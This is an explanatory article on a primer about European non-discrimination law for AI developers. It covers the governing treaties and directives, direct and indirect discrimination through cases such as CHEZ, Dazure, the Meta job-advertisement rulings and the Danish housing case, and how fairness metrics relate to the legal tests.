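# "Non-discrimination law in Europe: a primer for non-lawyers" by Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska, Hacker and Fabris

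## What is the primer, and which laws does it introduce?

Non-discrimination law forbids employers, shops, landlords and public authorities to put people at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, gender or age. In Europe, two international organisations and more than forty national legislatures make these rules, which overlap. In *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024) introduced the rules in ten pages to readers without legal training. They wrote it mainly for computer scientists and people who use artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that ranks job applicants or prices insurance can break the law without anyone intending it.

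Three of the four authors are legal scholars. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius is professor of ICT and law at Radboud University in Nijmegen, Nina Baranowska was a researcher there, and Philipp Hacker holds a chair in law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina in Germany. The fourth, Alessandro Fabris, is a computer scientist who works on algorithmic fairness. The European Union funded the primer through FINDHR, a project on discrimination in algorithmic hiring, where software filters or ranks candidates. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects (*Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*), FINDHR brought universities together with hiring firms, auditors of digital services and two NGOs. They planned a method for auditing recruitment systems, a guide for software developers and a 30-hour course.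 Engineers on such a project need to know some law, but few will read a textbook to learn it.

Baranowska uploaded the first version of the primer on 12 April 2024 and a revised one five days later. Some of its intended readers have used it. For example, Kristof Meding drew on it in a 2025 paper about algorithmic fairness and the EU's AI Act.

The primer states that its summaries are rough and should not be treated as legal advice. It describes EU directives and mentions national statutes only as examples. Leaving out national law is its most serious limit, because a directive is an EU law that each member state must turn into national law. A rejected applicant therefore normally sues under a national statute whose wording the primer does not give.

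### The Council of Europe and the European Union

Newcomers regularly confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union (EU), partly because of their names. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. The EU has 27 members, all of which also belong to the Council of Europe. The Council of the European Union is an EU institution where national ministers vote on legislation.

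The Council of Europe's main treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Its Article 14 guarantees the Convention's rights without discrimination "on any ground such as sex, race, colour", then lists more examples and ends with "or other status". Giegerich, in *Essentials of European Law*, calls this an accessory prohibition because a person can invoke Article 14 only in connection with another Convention right, such as respect for private life. Protocol 12, a later addition to the treaty, contains a broader ban, but Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, counted only twenty states that had joined it by October 2020. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals against states, and its judgments bind the state that loses.

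The EU has a separate Charter of Fundamental Rights, which dates from 2000 and became binding in 2009. Under Article 20, everyone is equal before the law, and Article 21 bans discrimination on a long list of grounds. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and it binds member states when they implement EU law. Unlike the Strasbourg court, the Court of Justice of the EU in Luxembourg usually receives discrimination cases from national judges who are unsure what an EU rule means. The Court of Justice interprets the rule, and the national judge then decides the dispute. Most of what lawyers know about the directives' key concepts comes from these rulings.

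Both treaties are addressed to public authorities, but they can also affect companies such as insurers and recruitment platforms. The Convention does so indirectly. Nobody can sue a company in the Strasbourg court, but a person can complain there that the state failed to protect her against the company, and states that want to avoid such judgments have to legislate. Lawyers call this influence on relations between private parties horizontal effect. EU law works in a more practical way, because the national statutes that implement the directives bind companies directly. The Luxembourg court has occasionally gone further. In *Egenberger* (2018), it held that, in a field covered by EU law, a job applicant could rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against a private employer, a Protestant charity.

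Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues contrast this with the US Bill of Rights, which restrains government and generally gives no claim against a business. The contrast is useful for readers who learned about discrimination from American sources and may assume that human rights have nothing to do with private employers. But it is easy to overstate, because American companies must also comply with statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and European victims mostly sue under ordinary statutes too. The two systems differ more in the law underlying those statutes and in what a court may do when the statutes fall short.

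### Which characteristics the directives cover, and where

The primer introduces four directives. The Racial Equality Directive and the Employment Equality Directive both date from 2000. The Gender Goods and Services Directive followed in 2004, and the Recast Directive of 2006 consolidated older rules on equal treatment of men and women at work. Between them they protect six characteristics, but unevenly:

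| Protected characteristic | Employment | Goods and services | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Racial Equality Directive | Racial Equality Directive | Racial Equality Directive |
| Gender | Recast Directive | Gender Goods and Services Directive | Not covered |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Employment Equality Directive | Not covered | Not covered |

(Vocational training counts as employment here.)

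The four directives protect all six characteristics in employment, but only ethnicity and gender when someone buys a product, rents a flat or applies for a loan. A developer of CV-screening software therefore has to consider age discrimination, while a bank whose model gives borrowers lower scores for being seventy does not violate the directives, though it may violate national law.

The primer's summary of the Racial Equality Directive, in the version of 12 April 2024, omits education, which Article 3 of the directive expressly covers along with social protection and healthcare. The omission is small, but it could mislead the non-lawyers for whom the primer is written. For example, the directive applies to a university that uses software to select students, or to watch them through a webcam during exams, if the software works worse for students of a certain ethnic origin. The Gender Goods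 and Services Directive, by contrast, does exclude education, as well as advertising and media content.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, tried to fill most of the gaps in protection in 2008. It proposed a directive that would ban discrimination by religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in social protection, education, and goods and services, including housing. The directive needs the support of every member state, which it has never had. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), a progress report from November, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal but later decided to keep it. A very large majority of states supported the latest draft, but three delegations did not. Opponents worried about the cost of adapting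 services for disabled people and about national control over education and social protection, and one delegation wanted those two areas removed from the directive. Agence Europe's *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed ‘anti-discrimination’ directive* (2025) identified the three as Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic.

The European Commission has since told ministers that the proposal is among its priority files for 2026. The European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory assembly of employers, unions and civil society groups, again urges swift adoption in its opinion *Union of Equality*. But objections remain after more than seventeen years of discussion and much redrafting. Adoption requires unanimity, so a single government can block the proposal, and developers should plan with the table as it stands.

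### Open and closed lists

The directives' six characteristics form a closed list, so a claimant whose disadvantage is unconnected to any of them has no case under the directives, however arbitrary the treatment. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in an article first published in 2022, compare this with two other types of ban. Article 20 of the Charter is fully open. It names no characteristics, so in theory it covers unequal treatment based on the make of a person's car as much as on ethnicity. Article 14 of the Convention and Article 21 of the Charter fall in between. They list characteristics, but the words "such as" show that these are only examples. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call these lists semi-closed because the examples still constrain judges. The Strasbourg court interprets "other status" in light of the characteristics listed before it and does not accept every conceivable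 distinction.

Even under an open list, courts demand much stronger reasons for a distinction by ethnicity or gender than for one by postcode. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius find four explanations in legal theory for this stricter scrutiny: people often cannot change the trait; distinctions based on it tend to rest on stereotypes; the people concerned may be a vulnerable minority; and a history of exclusion makes it more likely that hostility influenced the decision. Some of these explanations fit income rather well, so the authors think socio-economic status may gradually gain recognition.

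For now, discrimination based on income or wealth usually falls outside non-discrimination law. None of the four directives lists either ground. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues quote 2014 advice to a life insurer, in which the Dutch non-discrimination authority found that national equal treatment law does not prohibit discrimination on the basis of income. Where low income correlates with an immigrant background, however, charging poor people more may still amount to indirect discrimination by ethnicity, which is a neutral-looking practice that hits a protected group harder without sufficient justification. The Convention and the Charter do mention "property" and "social origin", but a customer cannot simply invoke either treaty against a shop.

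Machine learning widens the gap because it produces distinctions that no legislature thought of. Dutch car insurers charged some people more if their house number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C, presumably because the insurers had found a correlation with accidents. A web shop could charge more to people who use a certain browser because its users pay little attention to prices. If such a group does not overlap with a protected one, the directives do not protect its members, even though most people would find the surcharge strange.

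Closed lists have advantages, even if that looks like a good argument for open ones. A company can read a closed list and know what to avoid, whereas under an open clause it may wait years for a court ruling. An elected legislature also takes responsibility for each entry, and by adding one, such as sexual orientation, it publicly states that the trait should not count. But closed lists handle combinations of traits badly. A lesbian Muslim woman may face hostility that employers don't show to other lesbians or other Muslims, and a law with separate rules for religion and sexual orientation forces her to divide that experience between the two.

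Rigid rules also encourage evasion, sometimes by the authorities themselves. Blood banks in the Netherlands excluded sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV, but the relevant statute had no exception for public health. The Dutch Equal Treatment Commission reasoned that the exclusion concerned sexual behaviour and was therefore only indirectly about orientation, which allowed it to accept the health justification. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius grant that such manoeuvres add flexibility, but say they reduce the certainty that closed lists are supposed to provide.

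### National law and equality bodies

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law (2023)* describes the directives' approach as minimum harmonisation, which means that all member states must meet a common standard and may go beyond it as long as they respect the EU treaties. Many do. Dutch law also protects political opinion and civil status. Belgium lists wealth, and France has since 2016 protected people whose economic situation makes them vulnerable, so protection against discrimination based on income varies by country. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers age, disability, religion and sexual identity in standardised consumer transactions and private insurance. In that respect it already exceeds the EU minimum, which Germany has declined to raise for other member states. A developer who sells a scoring system in several countries therefore has to check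 each country's law. The primer refers readers to the 2022 edition of a comparison of national laws; the newer edition is the European network of legal experts in gender equality and non-discrimination's *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025* (2026).

The German government is reforming the General Equal Treatment Act, and Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), object that the draft ignores algorithmic discrimination. One of their examples is a Black delivery driver who lost access to his work account because a biometric identity check failed to recognise him. Face recognition makes more errors for groups that are underrepresented in the training data. The existing ban can still apply to algorithms without mentioning them, because it concerns how a company treats people, whatever tool it uses. But a driver in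 that position has little chance of seeing the error rates he would need to prove his case, and the legislature could address that problem in the reform.

Because few victims go to court alone, EU law requires every member state to have an equality body, a national authority that helps victims and promotes equal treatment. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issues non-binding opinions on individual complaints, while some other bodies may take cases to court. Enforcement is still weak. In its report on 2021 to 2025, the European Commission wrote that effective recourse "remains a considerable challenge" more than 25 years after the first directives.

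A month after the primer appeared, the EU adopted two more directives to strengthen equality bodies, 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 (listed in European Equality Law Review, 2025). It needed two because the EU treaties prescribe a different procedure for laws on gender equality at work. The directives set minimum standards for the bodies' independence, resources and powers, including the power to investigate and to take part in court proceedings. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to comply. The preambles also call for enough staff and technical means to assess automated systems, including AI, though governments may not fund this.

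Equality bodies now at least have a common procedure. The Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026) describes the April pilot of an assessment method that it developed, with EU funding, alongside equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal. The method was launched in Brussels in September. Anadolu Ajansı's *Avrupa'da ayrımcılığa katkıda bulunan yapay zeka sistemlerinin tespiti için rehber hazırlandı* (2026), a Turkish news report, sets out the steps. Staff identify the algorithmic system behind a complaint, collect the information they need to assess it, examine the case both legally and technically, and look for remedies if they find discrimination. The two-year project concerned AI in public administration, so it is not yet clear how well the method works against a private recruiter that is unwilling to explain its software.

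## When does European law treat a practice as discrimination?

European law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that appears neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The law bans it only if the organisation has no objective justification for the practice. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues compare direct discrimination to disparate treatment in American law, and indirect discrimination to disparate impact, but they warn that indirect discrimination and disparate impact are not exactly the same.

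### Direct discrimination

The primer's example comes from *Feryn* (2008). A Belgian garage-door company was looking for fitters, and one of its directors said publicly that it could not hire "allochtonen", a Dutch word for people of foreign descent, because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. According to course slides by ERA, the Academy of European Law, the Court of Justice decided that such a statement is direct discrimination in itself, even if no victim can be identified. The Court reasoned that such statements would discourage people from applying.

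The customers' preferences gave the company no defence. An organisation can justify direct discrimination only on grounds listed in the legislation, most of which are narrow. An employer may require a characteristic that is genuinely necessary for the job, as when a theatre casts a role, and states may allow measures that compensate for past disadvantage. The exception for age is much broader, because the Employment Equality Directive lets member states permit direct differences of treatment by age if these are a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy. This is why compulsory retirement is often lawful. The primer's version of 12 April 2024 says that the justifications for direct and indirect discrimination differ, but it never lists the ones for direct discrimination. A developer could read it without learning that a good business reason, which may justify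 indirect discrimination, usually cannot justify direct discrimination.

### Indirect discrimination, element by element

The leading case on indirect discrimination is *CHEZ* (2015), which the primer cites without describing the facts. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mostly Roma district on poles, six or seven metres above the ground. In other districts the meters were at about 1.70 metres, where customers could read them. The company said that people in the mostly Roma district tampered with meters and tapped the network. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop there and was not Roma, complained that she could not check her bill.

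The definition of indirect discrimination first requires an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice. The Court says this means one that relies on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". If a factor is equivalent to the characteristic, the practice isn't neutral and falls under direct discrimination. Much of the later argument about algorithms concerns what counts as equivalent.

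The practice must also put the protected group at a particular disadvantage. Bulgarian law had required harm to a right or legitimate interest, which the Court rejected as too strict. The disadvantage need not be serious or obvious, but it must fall mainly on people of a certain ethnic origin. The residents easily met this test, since they could not read their meters and the company treated them as likely thieves. Claimants often prove disadvantage with statistics, but the Court has set no fixed threshold.

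The organisation can then try to justify the practice, first by showing that it has a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims, but the company had to show that tampering was a real problem in the district, and the Court did not accept "common knowledge" as proof. The practice must also be appropriate, meaning that it helps achieve the aim. Placing meters out of reach probably does reduce tampering.

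Finally, the means must be necessary. The company's case was weak here because the Bulgarian equality body had pointed out that other distributors had abandoned high meters and used other techniques against fraud. The Court added that even if no alternative existed, the harm could be out of proportion to the aim, since the measure affected every household in the district, honest or not. The primer includes this proportionality test in the word "necessary". That is fine for a first introduction, but an organisation can show that no alternative existed and still fail on proportionality.

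### Intent and the burden of proof

None of these elements depends on what the organisation intended or knew. The primer explains that an employer is responsible for its software's bias even if it can prove it was unaware of it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) gives recruiters the same warning in its guidance *Recruiter of computer?*. In 2023 the institute considered the case of Breeze, a dating app that suspected its matching system disadvantaged dark-skinned users. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) report in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that Breeze had good reason to think so. The institute told Breeze to prevent this, although nobody had designed the system to do it.

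The same is true of direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer turned down a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover her sick pay. The Court of Justice held that refusing someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason, and that liability does not depend on fault. The primer's comparison with the United States is imprecise on this point, because a disparate treatment claim there generally requires proof of discriminatory intent.

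The claimant must first establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination has occurred. The respondent must then prove that it has not, or that the practice is justified. In *Feryn*, the director's statement was enough to create this presumption, and the company would have had to show that its actual hiring did not match his words. American law divides the burden of proof differently in employment disparate impact cases. The employer must show that a practice is job-related and a business necessity, but if it succeeds, the claimant must identify a less discriminatory alternative. In Europe, necessity is part of the justification, so the respondent must address alternatives itself.

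The burden of proof shifts to the defendant only after the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, and applicants rejected by software rarely have the data they would need to do this. In *Feryn*, the evidence came from the employer's statements to the press, but a ranking model produces no such statements.

### The Dazure advice

The primer's main example is the 2014 advice to Dazure, a Dutch company that sold life insurance online. Such a policy pays the insured person's partner when that person dies, so an insurer wants to charge more if it expects an early death. People with low incomes die younger on average. Dazure asked customers for their postcode rather than their income, looked up the average income in that area and charged a higher premium where incomes were lower. It also asked a few other questions, such as whether they smoked. Because low income correlates with an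 immigrant background in the Netherlands, Dazure asked the Dutch non-discrimination authority, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whether its pricing was lawful.

The authority first ruled out direct discrimination, since Dazure asked about postcodes and not about ethnicity. Pricing by postcode was an apparently neutral practice, but it caused a particular disadvantage because it led on average to higher premiums for people with an immigrant background. The advice therefore depended on whether the practice was justified.

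Dazure said it wanted to charge each postcode category as little as it could and to spare customers paperwork. The authority accepted this as a real business need that was not in itself discriminatory. To assess whether using postcodes was an appropriate means, it consulted two academics specialising in insurance pricing and health economics, who confirmed that income predicts life expectancy well. On necessity, the authority found no equally practical alternative that avoided indirect discrimination. It considered the disadvantage proportionate to the aim and concluded that Dazure could keep using postcodes.

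The reasoning is orderly, but two steps seem to favour the insurer. First, if the aim is the lowest premium *per postcode category*, pricing by postcode is bound to seem necessary. A broader aim, such as collecting enough to cover the expected payouts, would have allowed more alternatives to be considered, including detailed health questions or one premium for everybody. Second, the expert evidence, as the primer reports it, concerned income, whereas Dazure used the average income of a neighbourhood, so a well-paid person in a poor area pays a premium based on her neighbours' life expectancy. The primer also gives no figures for the difference in premiums, so readers cannot judge the finding on proportionality.

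A poor customer without an immigrant background paid the same surcharge but had no legal ground for complaint, because income itself is not a protected characteristic under Dutch equal treatment law.

Dazure is a good teaching example, though the primer says that it involved no AI. It has limited value as a precedent because the authority gave advice at the insurer's own request, without a claimant to contest the facts, and applied the Dutch statute that implements the directive. The postcode formula was also easier to assess than many algorithms, because everyone could see which factor raised the price.

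### Meta's job advertisements

Eleven years later the same authority decided a case about a system that learns from data. Global Witness, a campaign group, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, complained about how Facebook distributes job advertisements. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes the test behind the complaint. In 2022 and 2023 Global Witness placed advertisements for real jobs in several countries, including the Netherlands and France. Men received 90.9% of the advertisements for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women received 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. Meta, Facebook's owner, does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, so the skew had to come mainly from how the algorithm chose its audience. The algorithm learns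 from what users click on, so existing habits can determine who sees a job advertisement.

The institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that this was prohibited indirect discrimination by gender. The steps it applied to Dazure also apply here. Showing advertisements to people who seem likely to respond is an apparently neutral practice, but it disadvantages women who would have applied for the mechanic's job and men who would have liked to teach small children. The outcome differed from that of the Dazure case because of the evidence. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a statement by the claimants' lawyers, explains that the experiment established a presumption of discrimination and that Meta failed to rebut it. The institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm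 for stereotyping and to take measures against it.

In the lawyers' account, the case was decided on proof, and Meta's reasons for the practice apparently played no part. If Meta had tried to justify the practice, it would probably have failed to show that it was necessary. Relevant advertising is a legitimate aim, and predicting clicks is a sensible way to achieve it. However, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (CNN) that Meta had already changed its American system for housing, employment and credit advertisements after lawsuits there. A company that runs a less discriminatory version in one country will struggle to explain why it cannot do so in another, much as the Bulgarian electricity company struggled once its competitors had lowered their meters.

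France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found indirect discrimination based on sex, which Meta disputes (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

### Can an organisation be fined?

The primer's abstract, in the version of 12 April 2024, says that an organisation "can be fined for indirect discrimination" even if it or its AI system discriminated by accident. It is right that indirect discrimination can be accidental, but whether it can lead to a fine depends on the country, because the directives require sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and let member states choose them. In *Feryn*, the Court of Justice mentioned several possible sanctions: a public finding of discrimination, an order to stop, damages and, where appropriate, a fine. Germany's General Equal Treatment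 Act relies mainly on compensation for the victim. The body of the primer makes only the narrower claim that the organisation is "responsible".

In *Braathens* (2021), a Swedish case, an airline had singled out a passenger for an extra security check. The airline offered to pay the compensation claimed but would not admit discrimination. The Court held that national law must still let the passenger get a court to rule on whether he had suffered discrimination, because paying a modest sum without such a ruling is not a sufficiently effective remedy.

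Neither ruling against Meta imposed a fine. The Dutch ruling is not legally binding, though a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer whom Dotto interviewed, thought it could lead to fines from the data protection regulator, but those would fall under a different law. The Defender of Rights recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on its measures, according to a Reuters story on LexisNexis. "Can be held liable" would have been a safer phrase for the abstract.

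### Proxies and the Danish housing case

The primer distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination by whether an organisation decides on the basis of a protected characteristic. Many algorithms are hard to classify as either. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its engineers discovered that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The tool could do this without data on applicants' gender because the word was a proxy, a feature that correlates with a protected characteristic.

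The defences available to a company depend on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. A company accused of indirect discrimination can argue that its predictions are accurate and that it needs them, but accuracy is generally no defence to direct discrimination. For example, women live longer than men on average, and life insurers used to set premiums accordingly under an exemption in the Gender Goods and Services Directive. The Court of Justice struck down the exemption in *Test-Achats* (2011), and since December 2012 insurers have had to charge new customers the same regardless of sex, however accurate their mortality tables are. Dazure could rely on expert evidence about life expectancy only because the authority had classified the postcode as neutral.

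On the conventional view, whether an algorithm discriminates directly depends on its inputs. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, says that an algorithm discriminates directly if a variable, category or selection instrument explicitly refers to a protected group. Such discrimination is lawful only under a statutory exception. The input test is easy to apply because a developer can check the list of features, but it is hard to reconcile with the Meta ruling. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the data points in its algorithm, which suggests direct discrimination under the guide's definition. The institute found indirect discrimination, which is what the complainants had asked about.

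In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, and that some biased systems discriminate directly under existing law. Courts already find direct discrimination when a neutrally worded criterion is inherently tied to a protected group, as pregnancy was in *Dekker*. In a British case from 1990, a council gave free swimming to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife swam free, and the House of Lords called this direct sex discrimination, although the council meant only to help pensioners. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth see no reason to treat a criterion more leniently because a machine found it, for example when a model learns to penalise attendance at a women's college.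 Direct discrimination requires no intent, so it does not matter that nobody chose the criterion deliberately.

Defenders of the narrower view can reply that most proxies are much weaker than pregnancy, which occurs only in women. People of all kinds live in poor postcode areas, for example. Almost every feature in a large dataset correlates with some protected characteristic, so if correlation were enough for direct discrimination, hardly any scoring model could be lawful. The test of objective justification exists to separate acceptable correlations from the rest. This argument is strong against treating every proxy as direct discrimination, but weaker against Adams-Prassl and his co-authors, who claim only that some cases qualify.

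The Court of Justice had a chance to clarify the boundary in the Danish housing case, C-417/23, decided on 18 December 2025. Danish law requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in "transformation areas", formerly "hard ghetto areas". An area qualifies if for five years it has met at least two of four criteria on unemployment, education, crime and income, and at least half of its residents are "immigrants and their descendants from non-Western countries" (de Vries and Ganty, 2026, *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*). A neighbourhood with the same social problems but fewer such residents is classed as a "vulnerable area", and its tenants do not face restructuring. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen who stood to lose their homes argued that this was ethnic discrimination.

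The Court of Justice of the European Union left the decision to the Danish judges but told them what to look for. According to the ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the law discriminates directly if it was adopted on the basis of most residents' ethnic origin and leaves all residents worse off than those of comparable areas. A higher risk of losing one's lease counts as being worse off. The Court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), adds that a criterion covering many ethnic origins can still be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnic origin, and that preparatory documents may help to prove the link.

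Part of this supports the broader view of direct discrimination. The law may discriminate directly even though a Danish-born tenant with Danish parents faces the same risk of eviction as her neighbours, so a proxy does not have to match the protected group perfectly. But the Court also repeated its statement from *Jyske Finans* (2017) that nationality or country of birth alone cannot establish ethnic origin. In that case, a lender demanded extra identification from a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, and the Court found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination, as de Vries (2025) notes in *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*. De Vries and Ganty call this a loophole, because in practice a single feature, such as a surname, can lead people to treat someone as foreign.

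If the Danish judges found no direct discrimination, they had to consider whether there was indirect discrimination and whether it could be justified. Promoting social cohesion is a legitimate aim, but the Court doubted that the law pursued it consistently, since equally deprived areas with fewer non-Western residents were exempt. It also called the loss of a home "a most extreme form of interference" with a fundamental right, and any justification would have to outweigh that interference. De Vries and Ganty thought the judgment left the national court little or no room to rule out direct discrimination.

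The Danish Supreme Court has since ruled in a separate case against tenants of the Nøjsomhed estate in Helsingør, whose landlord had given notice to the residents of seven stairwells in 2020 (Jyllands-Posten, *Højesteret*, 2026). The criterion of non-Western origin was a central issue, but the judges held on 23 November 2026 that the terminations were not direct discrimination. They evidently rejected the claim of indirect discrimination too, since Politiken's *En af de mest betændte sager i dansk boligpolitik er nu afgjort* (2026) summarised the outcome as neither unequal treatment nor discrimination. If a statute that names non-Western immigrants can survive a challenge in a national court, a claimant will find it even harder to show that a model discriminates directly through postcodes and browsing habits.

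C-417/23 does not settle how to classify such a model. A trained model may lack the explicit criterion and legislative history that the Danish law had. A court would probably turn to the closest equivalents, such as the developers' reasons for choosing certain features and their test results. What an organisation learns after deployment could also matter, because *CHEZ* covers practices that an organisation introduced *or maintained* for reasons related to ethnic origin. A company that learns from an audit that its model has effectively reconstructed ethnicity, and keeps it for that reason, is in a weaker position than one that never suspected it.

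## Can a fairness metric show that an AI system discriminates?

Computer scientists usually look for discrimination by calculating a fairness metric, a statistic that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups. In the 12 April 2024 version of the primer, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues do not analyse the legal weight of these metrics, and mention them only once, when they explain that the AI Act requires developers to document them. But their account of the legal test shows why no metric can settle a case. A court must also decide whether the measured difference between groups is a particular disadvantage and whether the organisation can justify it, and both decisions depend on facts that the calculation leaves out.

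### Four metrics and a hiring example

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which applicants to interview. It tests the software on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, after recruiters have rated each of them as qualified or unqualified. In both groups, the software selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
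| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
| All selected | 52 | 31 |

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the software selects an applicant, Q = 1 means the recruiters consider her qualified, and G is her group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the proportion of group A that the software selects.

- **Demographic parity** requires the same selection rate in both groups: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The rates here are 52% and 31%, a ratio of 0.60, so the software fails.
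- **Equalised odds** requires that qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups, and that unqualified applicants do too: P(D = 1 | Q = q, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Q = q, G = B) for q = 1 and q = 0. The software passes, with 80% and 10% in each group.
- **Predictive parity** requires that the same proportion of those selected are qualified: P(Q = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Q = 1 | D = 1, G = B). The software fails, with 92% in group A and 77% in group B.
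- **Conditional demographic parity** requires equal selection rates among people who share some relevant feature X, such as a driving licence for a driver's job: P(D = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D = 1 | X = x, G = B) for every x. If X is the recruiters' rating, this is the same as equalised odds, and the software passes.

Tuning the software would not let it satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity. Let p be the proportion of a group that is qualified, t the selection rate among the qualified and f the rate among the unqualified. The group's overall selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same in both groups, as equalised odds requires, the gap between their selection rates is (p_A − p_B)(t − f), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The gap disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if t = f, which would make the software no better than a lottery at picking qualified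 applicants. Software that made no mistakes would select 60 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the ratio of the selection rates would fall to 0.50.

Predictive parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. Under equalised odds, the software selects the same share t of qualified applicants and the same share f of unqualified applicants in each group. If a share p of a group's applicants is qualified, the qualified share of those selected is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). This is lower in the group with the lower p unless the software never selects an unqualified applicant.

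The employer could therefore advertise that its software treats equally qualified people equally, while a critic reports that group B gets 40% fewer interviews, and both would be right. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks the metric that makes a system look fair.

Each metric also implies a view about what may justify unequal results, so choosing between them is a moral and legal decision. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* explains that using demographic parity means assuming that the rating should not count, either because the recruiters misjudged people or because the rating reflects past injustice that the employer does not want to repeat. Using equalised odds means accepting the rating as a reason for unequal results, and with it the status quo.

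### What would a court ask?

A court would first ask whether 31 interviews against 52 is a particular disadvantage. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) reports that guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission suggest that a selection rate of 80% or less of the favoured group's rate usually indicates disparate impact. The ratio in the example is 0.60, well below that threshold. Much technical work aims at this threshold, and some vendors of hiring software test against it.

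EU law has no such number. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service to claim compensation for unfair dismissal. 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, and the Court thought the women's percentage did not appear to be considerably smaller. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. The women's rate was 89% of the men's. The gap in the hiring example is much larger, so a court would probably find a disadvantage there. But the choice of ratio matters. The gap in *Seymour-Smith* looks much worse if failure rates are compared, because women were 38% more likely than men to fail the requirement (31.1% against 22.6%).

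Sample size matters too. If ten people from each group had applied and the software had selected five from one group and three from the other, the ratio would still be 0.60, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Courts also consider why a gap exists. *YS v NK* (2020) concerned a cut to large company pensions that affected more men than women. The Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion, reasoned that this difference only reflected men's higher pay and their over-representation in management. Since the cut did not worsen existing inequality between the sexes, she thought it needed less justification. On that reasoning, the 21-point gap would need stronger justification if group B were a minority that employers have long excluded, even though the ratio would still be 0.60.

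A court would then have to ask whether the recruiters' ratings are sound, because the employer's best argument depends on them. Suppose the recruiters underestimated group B, and 20 of the 70 applicants they rated unqualified could in fact do the job. Group B then has 50 qualified applicants. The software selects 24 of the 30 whom the recruiters recognised but, at the 10% rate for applicants rated unqualified, only two of the other 20. A qualified member of group B therefore has a 52% chance of an interview, against 80% in group A if the ratings there are correct. The software would still satisfy equalised odds if the metric were calculated from the recruiters' ratings.

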